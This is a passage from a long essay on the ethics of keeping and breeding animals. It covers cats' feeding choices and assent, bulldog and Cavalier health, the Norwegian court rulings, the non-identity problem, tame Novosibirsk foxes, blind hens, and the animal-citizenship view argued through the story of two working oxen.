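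Cats are different. For *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) recruited twenty pet cats that lived much as Molly does. All were neutered, lived indoors and had no other cat in the home. The researchers gave each cat a plastic puzzle, from which it had to scoop food with a paw, and an ordinary tray of the same size. Three cats refused to use the puzzle. The other seventeen each had ten thirty-minute trials, with equal amounts of food in the puzzle and on the tray.

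None of the seventeen cats ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. The researchers classed eight as freeloaders, five as weakly willing to work and four as willing. Benedict, a ten-year-old male and one of the most willing, ate 83 grams from the puzzle and 83 from the tray. But in every trial they filmed, he ate from the tray first, so he seems to have worked for his food only because he was still hungry.

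Delgado and colleagues suggest that cats save energy where they can. They cite a study in which free-roaming cats in managed colonies were inactive almost 90% of the time and hunted less than 1% of the time. Cats may also differ from pigs and pigeons because they tend to lie in wait for food instead of searching for it over long periods. Pet dogs seem to be similar to cats, as a 2024 study reported that they show no preference for working for food, although they are willing to.

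The experiment measured whether cats like effort, not whether they care about control. A cat that ignores the puzzle and eats from the tray has still made a choice and got what it wanted. Its choice to avoid effort does not show that it would like someone else to decide for it.

A better test of control gives two animals the same reward but lets only one of them bring it about. McGowan and colleagues did this with twelve beagles in *Positive affect and learning* (2014). Each dog took both roles at different stages. In one, it gained access to food, a person or another dog by operating a device it had learned to use. In the other, it got the same reward as its partner whatever it did. The dogs wagged their tails more and were more active when they had earned the reward. They may have enjoyed succeeding, or they may have been excited because they could tell when the reward was coming. The sample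 was also small, and the results may not apply to cats.

Suppose a larger experiment compared cats that could open a flap with cats whose owners opened the door for them at the same times. If the cats with flaps were calmer, Chappell and Cochrane could keep their theories and just advise owners to fit flaps. Experiments like this can settle whether control contributes to a cat's welfare, and how much. They are less help in deciding whether control is good for a cat in itself, because researchers can measure only signs of what the cat feels or wants.

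An experiment cannot settle whether a cat is entitled to decide some things even when its decisions make it worse off. Someone who believed in that entitlement could go on believing in it if the flaps had no effect on the cats' mood, or slightly lowered it, so the case for it has to rest on something other than the cats' mood.

### When a cat's choice should be final

Pepper and Healey make such a case in *Interspecies Justice*, a paper they wrote before their attack on pet keeping. They argue that animals sometimes have a right to self-determination. An animal with this right over some matter has the final say about it, and nobody may overrule the animal for its own good.

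They model this on a patient who refuses a life-saving operation. If she is competent, her refusal settles the matter, and the surgeon may not weigh it against the years of life she would gain. This is a problem for Chappell's claim that something must have gone wrong with a right if it works against its holder's interests, since the patient may die because of hers. Chappell could answer that people do better in the long run if everyone respects such refusals, because people usually know their own lives best. But a cat sometimes knows best too, for example about whether it wants to be stroked.

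On Pepper and Healey's account, an animal has the right if it has a strong enough interest in deciding the matter and is competent to decide it. Competence depends on the matter, just as a person may be competent to drive a car but not to prove a difficult theorem. A cat understands enough to choose between a warm kitchen and a snowy garden.

Pepper and Healey illustrate this with Hubert, a stray cat whom a man called Dan looks after during a Canadian winter. When Dan opens the door and calls him, Hubert usually comes in, but sometimes he prefers to sit in the snow, where he risks frostbite or being hit by a car. They say Dan would still violate Hubert's rights by carrying him inside. But if a deadly virus is spreading among the local street cats, they think Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated, however much the cat struggles, because Hubert cannot understand what the vaccine is for.

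The virus does not seem so different from the cars. Hubert may have learned that cars are frightening, but he does not know how long they take to stop on ice. If a cat must understand the main risks before its choice is final, very few cats are competent to decide whether to go out. Molly, who has never been near a road, is certainly not competent. Her owner could then keep her in for her own good, and her right to self-determination would cover only smaller things, such as where she sleeps and when she plays.

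Healey and Pepper's later paper contains a possible reply. They say that a dog needs restraining near a busy road only because people have made it live in such a place. That may be a reason not to bring more cats into cities, but Molly already lives in one, and her owner cannot make its roads safe for her.

Pepper and Healey think an animal's wishes count even where it is not competent. They describe a cat, Sorenson, who is terrified of the vet and has some minor stiffness that surgery would correct. He cannot understand the operation, so he does not have the final say. His owner should perhaps still spare him the trip, because the distress would be worse than the stiffness. Chappell and Cochrane could agree with all of this, since it is a judgement about Sorenson's welfare.

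### How assent differs from consent

If cats have rights over their own bodies, people need some way of knowing when they may touch a cat. Adult humans use consent for this. A woman who tells a friend to come in temporarily waives her right to keep him out of her house, and she means to do so. Pepper and Healey argue that animals cannot consent, because they do not know that they have rights or that they can waive them. A dog may know what a walk involves, but when it runs to the door it does not intend to give permission.

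A person can also want something without consenting to it. A patient may hope her doctor will operate but still refuse consent for religious reasons, in which case the doctor must not operate.

An animal can assent without thinking about rights and without being enthusiastic, so a dog that willingly puts up with a brushing assents to it. Pepper and Healey nevertheless give assent much the same moral effect as consent, since it can permit treatment that would otherwise violate the animal's rights. For example, a man may pick up his pet rat and put her inside his shirt if she climbs onto his open hand.

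Assent has this effect only if the animal understands well enough what is going on and has a real chance to refuse. It does not count if the animal is giving in to a threat of violence or of being denied something it needs. The evidence of assent must also be stronger when more is at stake. It may be enough that a cat sits indifferently while someone strokes it, but a rider needs a clearer sign from a horse.

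Molly assents to many things by this standard. She climbs onto her owner's lap, and she walks off when she has had enough. But she has not assented to living indoors, because nobody has ever given her a chance to refuse and she does not know what she would be refusing. Her calm is good evidence that she is not suffering, but it barely supports the claim that she has accepted living indoors.

In *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey use the idea of assent to argue that people need not end all their dealings with animals. They now want to abolish pet keeping. The two positions are compatible, because a cat can accept an evening on someone's lap without accepting that this person controls the rest of its life. It is harder to say what it would take for a cat to accept living with someone at all.

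### Cats that choose their people

A cat would at least have to be able to leave. Salkeld describes a cat that had turned up at a guesthouse in Malaysia's Cameron Highlands three weeks before he met it, and had stayed. The guesthouse's owners gave it kibble and took it to the vet. In Türkiye, he learned, many people keep a tab at the vet for street cats that have chosen to live with them. Salkeld calls this the free-roaming model. The animals still depend on people to some extent, but nobody owns them, and they can choose who looks after them and how.

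The free-roaming model is a third possibility besides Chappell's well-kept pet and his starving stray, and it fits Pepper and Healey's account of assent much better than Molly's flat does. The guesthouse cat could have gone elsewhere, so its return each evening is some evidence that it assents to living there, though its choice is not entirely free if the guesthouse is the only place with food.

But roaming makes a cat's life more dangerous. Salkeld admits that many roaming cats suffer from illness and hunger, and he cites a Humane Society figure that a quarter of outdoor kittens die before they are six months old. The friendly cats that people meet at guesthouses are the ones that survived. Roaming cats also hunt, which is one reason the Australian Capital Territory does not allow cats outdoors without a leash. Salkeld thinks cities would have to become much more hospitable to animals before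 the model could work.

Welfarists can therefore judge the model place by place. They might favour it in a quiet village with a good vet and few rare birds, and reject it beside a motorway. But someone who believes that cats have a right to come and go has to either say how many more dead kittens she would accept for the sake of that right, or limit the right to cats that understand the dangers.

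Neither view supports opening the door for Molly, because she knows nothing about cars. But her owner could take her out on a harness, or enclose the balcony and leave its door open, and see what she does. If she spent every afternoon outside, he would learn that her contentment indoors was weaker evidence of her assent than he had thought. If she sniffed the air and went back to the radiator, he would have better evidence of her assent than four years of calm had given him, but still not very good evidence, because she has only ever known one flat.

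## Bulldogs and tame foxes: animals bred to suit people

Molly's owner can learn a little about Molly's contentment by opening the balcony door, but less if breeders have spent generations producing animals that are happy to stay. Breeders have also shaped pets' bodies, and those effects are easier to judge because we don't need a theory of freedom to see that a dog struggling to breathe is badly off.

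### How healthy flat-faced dogs are

The English bulldog could once bring down a bull. *Using the law to address harmful conformation in dogs* (2023) attributes people's taste for its present shape largely to breed standards that kennel clubs and show judges have enforced for a century or more. Even the healthiest bulldogs now tolerate exercise less well than other dogs.

Bulldogs also die young. O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues (2019), in *Disorders of Bulldogs under primary veterinary care in the UK in 2013*, searched the veterinary records of 445,557 British dogs, of which 1,621 were bulldogs. The bulldogs' median age at death was 7.2 years (6.7 for males and 7.9 for females). This is probably a little too low, because the breed was growing quickly (from 0.35% of dogs born in 2009 to 0.60% of those born in 2013), and in a growing breed more of the dogs that die in any one year are young.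 But *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs*, another study of veterinary practices in England, also found that bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs had shorter lives than three popular breeds of terrier, and more disorders of the nose and throat.

The main nose and throat problem in bulldogs is brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS. A bulldog's short muzzle contains too much soft tissue, which partly blocks the airway. Vets grade the syndrome from 0 to 3 after the dog trots for three minutes at four miles an hour. A grade 0 dog breathes silently, and a grade 1 dog may snore a little. A grade 2 dog is short of breath after the trot. A grade 3 dog wheezes all the time, and it may faint or its tongue may turn blue.

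The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023), the judgment that ended a lawsuit, reports figures for these grades from expert witnesses. In two British surveys from 2016 and 2017, 44% and 51% of bulldogs had grade 2 or 3. By 2022 the share had fallen to 18%, in a survey of more than 700 dogs. Some of that improvement is probably real, since breeders have become more careful about which dogs they mate. But breeders also tend to bring their better dogs to be tested, and the syndrome gets worse with age. In Norway the share was about 20%.

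Bulldogs also have trouble giving birth. The court heard that 66% of recent litters had arrived wholly or partly by caesarean section. Some breeders prefer to book the operation in advance, which they did for 49% of births. But almost a third of the bitches that had a chance to give birth naturally had emergency surgery.

Despite this, the bulldog's popularity in Britain has risen sharply over the past decade, according to *English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022). In a survey cited by Sentient Media, an outlet that campaigns for animals, 93% of owners of flat-faced dogs said they would choose the same breed again.

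### What the Norwegian courts decided

Norway's Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding that passes on genes that harm an animal's physical or mental functions, or that makes it less able to behave naturally. The Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and six breeders, arguing that nobody could breed English bulldogs or Cavalier King Charles spaniels without breaking this law.

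In January 2022, the Oslo District Court ruled against breeding either breed. In November, an appeal court agreed about Cavaliers but allowed people to go on breeding bulldogs from parents with mild BOAS or none. The Supreme Court upheld that result in October 2023, unanimously on bulldogs and by three votes to two on Cavaliers.

A Cavalier's skull is too small for its brain, which is as big as the brain of a dog twice its weight. Nearly every Cavalier has this malformation, but not all of them suffer from it. The majority accepted that at least 15% do. Those dogs may howl or scratch for no visible reason, and some are in such pain that their owners have to have them put down. In 2023, vets scanned 89 Norwegian Cavaliers used for breeding, presumably among the healthiest, and 43.8% already had large fluid-filled cavities in the spinal cord. One expert thought the selection methods used in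 England would take decades to make any progress.

The ruling on bulldogs is harder to defend. Justice Cecilie Østensen Berglund, who wrote for the majority, found that the suffering of the 20% with serious breathing problems crossed the legal threshold. She allowed the breeding anyway because severe cases were becoming rarer and the bulldog club had stopped using grade 2 dogs two months earlier. She admitted some doubt that this would be enough, and warned that a later court might decide differently if the numbers did not fall. The court's different treatment of the two breeds therefore depends mostly on a forecast. The Norwegian Kennel Club welcomed the ruling in *English Bulldogs can still be bred* and said organised breeders would not have to change anything. Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* reports that a Norwegian professor thought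 the court had made a mistake.

The two dissenting judges did not think Cavaliers were healthy, but they thought parliament had meant regulators, not courts, to decide the fate of old and familiar breeds.

The majority suggested crossing Cavaliers with other breeds as a quicker remedy. This would produce a new breed that looked like the Cavalier but lacked its worst diseases. But it would not make any Cavalier healthier, because the healthy puppies would be different dogs.

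### Whom does breeding a bulldog wrong?

This is the non-identity problem again, and it is harder here than it was with Ruby, because something has plainly gone wrong. Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, imagines a bulldog from a line of champions. She is likely to have bad hips, skin trouble and difficulty breathing, and she will die several years before an ordinary mongrel would. But her owners love her and pay for prompt treatment, and there is more good than bad in her life. The argument that her breeder did not harm her goes like this:

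1. Creating a dog harms it only if the dog ends up worse off than it would otherwise have been, or has a life not worth living.
2. This bulldog's life is worth living.
3. If the breeder had chosen healthier parents, this bulldog would never have existed.
4. Therefore creating her did not harm her.

Palmer compares the breeder with a woman who has a short illness and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will probably have serious disabilities but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she can expect to have a healthy child, but she does not wait. Most people think she should have waited, although the healthy child would have been a different person.

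The argument applies only to creating a dog, not to looking after one. If surgery would open the bulldog's airways and her owner can afford it but refuses, he makes that particular dog worse off.

It does not cover the bulldog's mother either. Palmer considers whether breeding unhealthy animals is wrong because it harms others, and concludes that it rarely is, since people mostly breed animals for someone's benefit. The only harm to others she mentions in the bulldog's case is the vet's bills. But the mother already exists when the breeder decides to mate her, and an operation she would not otherwise have needed makes her worse off. About two thirds of litters involve a caesarean, so this is a serious objection to breeding bulldogs. However, it does not explain what is wrong with breeding Cavaliers, and it would no longer apply if bulldogs' hips and heads changed enough for them to give birth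 easily.

Another way out is to say that the breeder has let down "the next puppy", whichever dog that turns out to be, just as a couple can leave their car to their fourth child before they know who that will be. Palmer replies that this fails for bulldogs, because every puppy that fits the description will have the flat face breeders choose and the health problems that come with it. The Norwegian evidence suggests that she overstates this. Two bulldogs with the same proportions can breathe very differently, so the next bulldog could well have been healthier. But Palmer also replies that the puppy actually born has lost nothing, however we describe it, and that reply still holds.

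Three answers remain, and it helps to test each on both bulldogs and an imaginary healthy breed, the Tilbury terrier. Tilburys have long muzzles, live for about fourteen years and give birth without help. They like almost everyone, and they sleep contentedly in a flat while their owners are at work.

**The impersonal view.** Palmer thinks the most promising answer is that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular individual. The breeder could have produced a healthier dog, which would have meant less suffering and more happiness. Palmer supports this view with an example of two scientists. One breeds mice disposed to get cancer, and the other gives healthy mice a drug that causes the same cancer at the same age. If only harm to individuals counted, only the second scientist would be open to moral criticism. The impersonal view avoids this conclusion, which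 seems absurd.

The impersonal view has odd results in other cases too. Palmer imagines a breeder who sells dogs that die of an untreatable disease at about two, for parents who know that their children will soon lose interest. These parents would not buy any other kind of dog, so no healthier dog misses out on a home. If the short lives are good while they last, breeding these dogs is not wrong on the impersonal view, and people may even be obliged to breed more. On this view, it also seems good to fill the world with dogs whose lives are barely worth living, as long as each one adds a little to total welfare.

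Tilburys easily meet this view's standard. On a farm, a more restless, independent dog may have a richer life than a Tilbury, but in a flat the restless dog would be miserable.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone pain, disease, deformity or early death harms them, even if they could not have existed without it. She compares their condition with that of a healthy member of their species, not with how their own life might have gone. By this standard, the breeder does harm the bulldog. Palmer finds it strange that whether one dog has been harmed should depend on how long other dogs live. If short-lived dogs became popular enough to be the norm, breeding them would no longer count as a harm on Harman's view.

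The Supreme Court of Norway said that judges should assess a breed's natural behaviour by what is natural for it today. It gave the example of the bulldog, which has changed from a fighting dog into a family dog. Under that test, if breeders remove a drive completely, there is no longer a basis for objecting that the dog cannot act on it.

A defender of Harman could drop the comparison with the species and say only that gasping for breath is bad for a dog. This is true, but every dog has some pain in its life, so the defender would need to say how much pain makes creating a dog wrong. A bulldog with grade 3 BOAS might suffer that much, but a Tilbury would suffer far less. Anyone who claimed that creating a Tilbury harms it would have to count its docility as a defect, like a bad hip, but Tilburys do not suffer from being docile.

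**A fault in the breeder.** Perhaps the breeder shows a bad attitude without wronging the dog. Palmer suggests that parents who ask for a two-year dog are unwilling to accept the commitment that keeping a pet involves. But she also notes that if the dogs are not harmed and have good lives, it is unclear why breeding them is a vice. The breeder may have thought about her own unease and decided it was unfounded.

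The reply works better for the short-lived dogs than for bulldogs. Someone who expects a puppy to struggle for breath, and breeds it anyway because judges like the face, cares too little about its suffering. We can say this without proving that the puppy would have been better off in some other life. With Tilburys, the judgment depends on the breeder's motives. One breeder might choose placid parents because placid dogs do well in homes, and another because placid dogs put up with neglect and their owners don't ask for refunds. Both could produce the same litter. So this reply, like the abolitionists' complaint that people have bred dogs to be servile, is about why someone bred the dog, and gives no reason to think there should be no Tilburys.

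Palmer does not think any of the answers is fully satisfactory. She still thinks it is wrong to breed unhealthy dogs when healthier ones are possible, and concludes that philosophers need a better theory. Derek Parfit, who first explored the problem in detail, went further and said that it should be concealed from people who might change their policies because of it. Palmer's view seems right for bulldogs, because we can be surer that breeding them is bad than that any of the four steps above is true. We can't be as sure that breeding Tilburys is bad. If it is, the reason must have to do with their having a temperament that suits people so well.

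### The tame foxes of Novosibirsk

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed foxes that were like dogs. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and took it over after his death. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, an article she wrote with Lee Dugatkin, she recalls putting on gloves two inches thick, opening each cage and putting a stick inside. Most of the foxes attacked or cowered at the back. A few just watched, and she bred from those.

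Each year the team tested hundreds of foxes and bred the tamest 10%, using tameness as the only criterion, according to Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*. The first few generations of calm foxes put up with people but did not seem to enjoy them. In the fourth and fifth generations, pups that could barely walk wagged their tails when Trut came near. In the sixth, some whined for attention and licked people's hands. Trut called these foxes the elite. They made up 2% of that generation and 10% of the next, according to Undark's *How to tame a fox and build a dog*. By 2017, after 58 generations, about 70% of the foxes were elite.

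Trut also checked that the pups were not just learning to be friendly from their mothers. She moved embryos from tame females into aggressive ones, and the other way round, and used coat colour to tell the pups apart. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, the tame pups ran to the cage door wagging their tails whenever a person appeared, and their aggressive foster mother growled at them, picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

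Belyaev started with 130 foxes from Soviet fur farms, not from the wild, and some of them already had the friendliness he selected for. Their ancestors came from farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. A photograph from 1922 shows one of those Canadian foxes lying in a breeder's arms. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) showed that much is wrong with the story people often tell, in which a few years of breeding turned a wild animal into a pet, and floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats appeared as by-products of tameness.

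The Canadian foxes sometimes had white patches and floppy ears too, so selection for tameness cannot have first produced these traits. Some differences between the tame foxes and an unselected group were also tiny. Pups' ears were slow to stand up in 0.23% of the tame foxes and 0.17% of the others. Curled tails became more common (9% against 1%), but a fox raises its tail when it is excited, so this may just reflect how the tame foxes felt about people. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, a small study of fox skulls, found that both groups of farmed foxes differed more from wild foxes than from each other, which gives the critics some support.

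Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that these tests were too strict and excluded features that nearly all domesticated animals share. The critics answered that tameness is the only such feature with good evidence, and that is because it is part of what people mean by domestication. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, say that the rest of the syndrome is a hypothesis nobody has tested properly.

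None of this casts doubt on the result that matters for the ethics of pets. By choosing which foxes had young, Belyaev and Trut made a rare, inherited liking for people common. The critics add that some foxes already had this liking before the breeding began.

### Is a bred liking an adaptive preference?

Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. His preference is adaptive, meaning that he formed it to fit what he could get. We distrust it because he used to want the grapes and would probably want them again if someone lowered the branch.

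Neither reason applies to an elite fox. It didn't give up a wish to avoid people, because it never had one. As far as anyone can tell, it would run towards a person who opened its cage. The young monk who has never heard of any other life is a closer comparison, since he had no earlier wish to give up either, but he could come to want other things if he saw more of the world. The foster pups did see an alternative, because they grew up with a mother who hated people and threw the pups back into the nest, and they still ran to the door.

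A tame fox's liking for human contact is not an adaptive preference in the usual sense, because no restriction on the fox's own life produced it. The breeding line could be said to have adapted, even though no single fox did, but it isn't clear that this is a reason to distrust the liking. Human parents evolved to love their babies because babies with loving parents survived, and we don't conclude that parents are mistaken about what makes them happy. If a fox enjoys having its neck scratched, the scratching is good for it now, whatever the reason its great-grandparents were bred.

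The foxes' living conditions are a better reason for caution. They live in cages on a farm, where a visit from a person may be the best thing that happens all day. Unselected foxes in similar cages do not show this liking for people, so it must come from the breeding. But an elite fox could still be more eager for company because it has little else to do, and that extra eagerness would be an ordinary adaptive preference.

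In March 1974, Trut moved into a small house with an elite fox called Pushinka, who could go wherever she liked indoors. After a difficult start, Pushinka lay by Trut's feet while Trut worked. She had pups in April, and she carried one over and put it in front of Trut. When Trut went out, Pushinka sometimes sat at the window until she came back. This suggests that Pushinka's fondness did not come only from boredom in a cage, although she was only one fox and the person taking the notes was very fond of her.

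Pushinka at the window also shows that an animal bred to love someone can miss them. Dogs form a bond with their owners that is similar to a baby's bond with its mother. Gábor, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2024) compared young pet dogs with young pet pigs, and only the dogs treated their owner differently from a stranger in the ways that mark this bond. Since pigs are domesticated too, the attachment probably comes from something specific to the history of dogs, perhaps selection for depending on people. Breeding that made dogs happier in company may therefore also have made them unhappier when left alone, as many are while their owners work.

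### Hens that cannot see the crowd

Hens in crowded sheds peck one another, sometimes badly, but blind hens do not. Two researchers, Ali and Cheng, therefore suggested that egg farmers use hens from a blind strain, which would make the farmers more money and give the hens better lives. No commercial breeder has taken up the idea, according to *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, but philosophers have argued about it since 1999.

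In *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, the philosopher Paul Thompson uses his phrase "the blind chicken problem" for any plan to make intensive farming easier on birds by changing their genes, whether this dulls their senses, removes a drive or alters how they behave. Most people find such plans repellent. But Thompson argues in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008) that attempts to say why have run into fallacies or assumed what they set out to prove.

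The non-identity problem is part of the reason. A farmer who blinded a sighted hen would harm her, but a hen from a blind strain never had sight to lose, and she would not exist if the farmer had chosen another strain.

The plan is awkward for welfarists, because they seem committed to it if it works. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, argue that even people who think only welfare matters have both empirical and theoretical reasons to resist it. A blind hen might, for example, find it harder to reach food, or be frightened by birds she cannot see coming. Seeing might also be good for a hen in itself, and farmers could give sighted hens more room. The last reply is the most natural, but it does not help if the farmer will never provide the room. The choice is then between sighted hens who get pecked and blind hens who don't, and a welfarist who still prefers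 the sighted hens has to explain what those hens gain from being able to see.

When the Norwegian government proposed the Animal Welfare Act, it wrote that breeding should not be used to make up for shortcomings in an animal's surroundings. It gave blind hens that do not peck as an example of what the law forbids.

That principle suggests distinguishing the hens from the foxes by asking what would happen if the animal's surroundings improved. A blind hen would be worse off in a meadow than a sighted one. Her blindness is an advantage only while the farmer keeps her in a bad shed. A tame fox in a large wooded enclosure would be no worse off for being tame, provided that the people who came by were kind, and it would also enjoy their company. A bulldog's flat face doesn't benefit it in any surroundings.

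The Tilbury terrier falls between the hen and the fox. Its love of company would be good for it almost anywhere. Its willingness to sleep all day is more like the hen's blindness, since it compensates for absent owners and a flat with nothing to do. On a farm, a Tilbury might sleep through a life that a livelier dog would have loved.

### How much a bred animal's contentment proves

Owners tend to judge a dog's health by its mood, which can mislead them. Sentient Media reports that 58% of people whose dogs had been diagnosed with BOAS said their dog had no breathing problem. A bulldog that can hardly breathe may still be delighted to see its owner, who can learn about its airway from the three-minute trot but not from its delight.

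It is harder to know what an animal's contentment shows about its situation as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of ordinary foxes are calm in a good enclosure and only 30% in a bad one. A fox is then three times as likely to be calm in a good enclosure as in a bad one, so its calm is useful evidence that the enclosure is good. Now suppose someone breeds the calmest foxes until 98% are calm in a good enclosure and 90% in a bad one. A fox's calm is now almost no evidence that its enclosure is good, because the fox would very likely be calm in a bad one too.

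Breeding foxes for contentment makes their contentment nearly useless as evidence of a good enclosure, but it hardly weakens distress as evidence of a bad one. Among the bred foxes, 2% are distressed in a good enclosure and 10% in a bad one, so distress is five times as likely in the bad one. Among the ordinary foxes, it was seven times as likely. The keeper of an animal bred this way should therefore take signs of distress very seriously, but should not be much reassured by their absence.

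A welfarist will object that if breeding changed how the enclosure feels to the fox, and not just how the fox behaves, then the enclosure is no longer bad for it. The objection is fair, and some evidence supports it. By the fifteenth generation, Dugatkin writes, the tame foxes had about half the stress hormones of wild ones. But their adrenal glands, which make those hormones, were also shrinking. A fox with smaller glands might produce less of the hormone even when it felt just as bad, so the lower levels don't show that the tame foxes felt better.

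Even if the foxes do feel better, they feel better about people, which is what the breeders selected for. Their other wants may not have changed. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion from 2025, describes junglefowl, the wild relatives of chickens, that researchers bred to be less afraid of humans. The birds still wanted to perch and dust-bathe. Similarly, a fox that adores its keeper may still want to dig. The keeper cannot tell from its wagging tail, but could find out by giving it some earth.

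A keeper who points to an animal's contentment as proof that it accepts being kept has a weaker argument if he, or someone he bought the animal from, bred it to be content. A ruler who decided for several generations which of his subjects had children could probably win every election, but his victories would be little evidence that he ought to rule. The animal's enjoyment is still a reason to treat it well and not to deprive it of company. But it cannot show that the breeder was entitled to create an animal that would accept being kept.

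On this view, Pushinka's behaviour is most informative where it went against her breeding. After fifteen generations of selection, she ought to have liked living in the house, but in her first days there she raced around and refused all food until Trut shared her own cheese and apple. For about a week she was sometimes so jittery that Trut thought she was close to a nervous breakdown. Her behaviour in those first days is much stronger evidence that the house did not suit her at first than her later weeks at Trut's feet are that it came to suit her.

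## Two working oxen and the case for animal citizenship

Bill and Lou were oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years, as part of its programme in sustainable agriculture. In 2012 Lou injured his leg while working, and Bill refused to pull with a new partner. The college decided to kill both oxen and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them at no cost, but the college refused, arguing that two retired oxen would go on eating and giving off greenhouse gases without saving any tractor fuel. It also claimed that the move would be so stressful that they would be better off dead.

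Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, use this story to explain their citizenship view. The college felt entitled to kill animals that had stopped being useful, while abolitionists thought nobody should have put Bill and Lou to work. Kymlicka and Donaldson think both sides missed the possibility that the oxen could have been members of the college community who worked there on fair terms and then retired.

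Welfarists can condemn the college too, because killing Lou deprived him of years of grazing with Bill. But if the oxen ate well and their handlers were gentle, a welfarist has little to complain about in the ten years before that. Kymlicka and Donaldson object to those years as well, because the college had no credible way of finding out whether Bill and Lou wanted to plough.

### From caste to membership

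Their argument begins with what domestication did to animals:

1. Humans took these animals' ancestors out of the wild, bred them to depend on people and put them to use.
2. This closed off more independent ways of life, at least for now.
3. Domesticated animals are therefore already members of human society, but as a caste that exists to serve it.
4. When a society has brought individuals in as a caste, justice requires it to make them full members, not to remove them.
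5. Citizenship is the legal form of full membership.
6. Therefore humans owe domesticated animals citizenship.

Step 4 relies on the history of slavery. Justice did not require anyone to send freed slaves to Africa or make them found a society of their own. Francione replies that freed slaves can run their own lives and domesticated animals cannot, but this shows only that an ox needs a different kind of membership, with more help. But step 4 is about individuals who already exist, so it may settle what the college owed Bill and Lou, but not whether anyone should breed another pair.

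Kymlicka and Donaldson add that domestication made citizenship possible as well as necessary. Fellow citizens have to be able to trust each other, communicate, cooperate and share a space, which people could do with Bill and Lou but not with spitting cobras or Bengal tigers. Parents let their children work beside the two oxen every day, even though an ox can crush a person against a wall just by backing up carelessly.

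Edmundson (2014), in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, doubts that the argument gets as far as citizenship. A Bostonian who has lived in London for years and has plenty of British friends does not thereby gain a right to become British, and Edmundson asks why a Boston terrier should be different. If the difference is that nobody bred the Bostonian to need Britain, and she can go home, then the argument rests entirely on the history of breeding. Edmundson asks why that injustice can't create a duty to make up for it without citizenship. Pets are also members of a family, and oxen are often co-workers, and both relationships bring duties that don't depend on politics. The college could have owed Lou a pension simply because he hurt his leg working for it.

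This is a good objection, and the best answer comes from Kymlicka and Donaldson's point about the science of animal welfare. Researchers might measure whether pigs raised for bacon have less stress hormone in pens or in stalls, but they take that purpose for granted. On the citizenship view, domesticated animals have as much right as humans to determine what their shared life is for. Compensation could leave that decision entirely to humans. So citizenship adds something if an ox can take part in such a decision, and otherwise Edmundson's shorter route looks better.

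### What citizenship would have given Bill and Lou

Citizens have a right to stay where they live, so if Bill and Lou were citizens, the college could not have evicted them or turned them loose. Kymlicka and Donaldson say this right would rule out a Dutch project that forced Heck cattle to live wild.

Citizens also have a right to protection from people and from disasters. When New Orleans evacuated before Hurricane Katrina, officials told residents to leave their pets behind, and many refused to go. A later federal law required emergency services to prepare to rescue pets, but not animals on farms or in laboratories, so it would not have covered an ox. Citizenship would also include a right to health care. Animals Count, a small British party, campaigned in 2010 for an "NHS for animals".

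Working animals would have labour rights, including safe conditions, disability benefits and retirement. Lou would have had a strong claim to these because he got hurt while working. The people who make the rules would also have to take the animals' interests into account when deciding what is good for the community. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the right to an identity, meaning a settled place among family and companions, is even more basic. Bill's place was presumably beside Lou. Owners who repeatedly resell an animal deprive it of such a place.

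Unlike most theories of animal rights, the citizenship view gives animals duties too. One is civility, which means not imposing undue burdens on others, so people may teach a dog not to bite or jump up. The other is contribution, and Kymlicka and Donaldson's examples include sheep that keep the grass short around solar panels.

Edmundson reports that some people will object to assigning animals duties they can't be blamed for breaking. Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, thinks the theory fails because animals are irreducibly innocent. Kymlicka and Donaldson agree that blame is probably out of place, but point out that animals still respond to norms. Bill and Lou, for example, took care not to kick or trample the students. This shows that oxen can follow a rule, but not that they have a duty to follow it. It may be clearer to say that people are permitted to teach a dog not to bite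 than that the dog has a duty not to.

Put that way, the duties sound more worrying. Some defenders of animal rights fear that citizenship will become one more excuse for training animals to suit people. Kymlicka and Donaldson take seriously the risk that humans will enforce the duties strictly and find reasons to put off the health care. While it was planning to eat Bill and Lou, the college spoke of them as members of a community of care and respect.

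They answer that any shared life requires restraint, and that wolves and primates also teach their young how to behave. The test is whether the rules allow every member to flourish. The rule against biting easily passes, because a dog that doesn't bite can go to more places and meet more people. But some owners have a dog's vocal cords cut to stop it barking, which is not for the dog's benefit.

The duty to contribute is harder to defend. Kymlicka and Donaldson say members should contribute in line with their own interests and inclinations. Suppose Lou would rather stand in a meadow than pull a plough. If his inclination excuses him, it is hard to see what the duty requires. If it does not, the college may make him plough, which is what the abolitionists feared. Kymlicka and Donaldson could say that Lou contributes by grazing, which keeps the meadow short, but then almost anything an ox enjoys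 would count as a contribution.

They are more convincing when they describe work as something an animal might miss. People who cannot get a job often lose company, skills and the feeling of being useful, and we think it unjust to shut disabled people out of work to protect them. Perhaps some oxen like having something to do. If so, humans should offer them work, but that doesn't justify requiring it.

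### Asking an ox about his work

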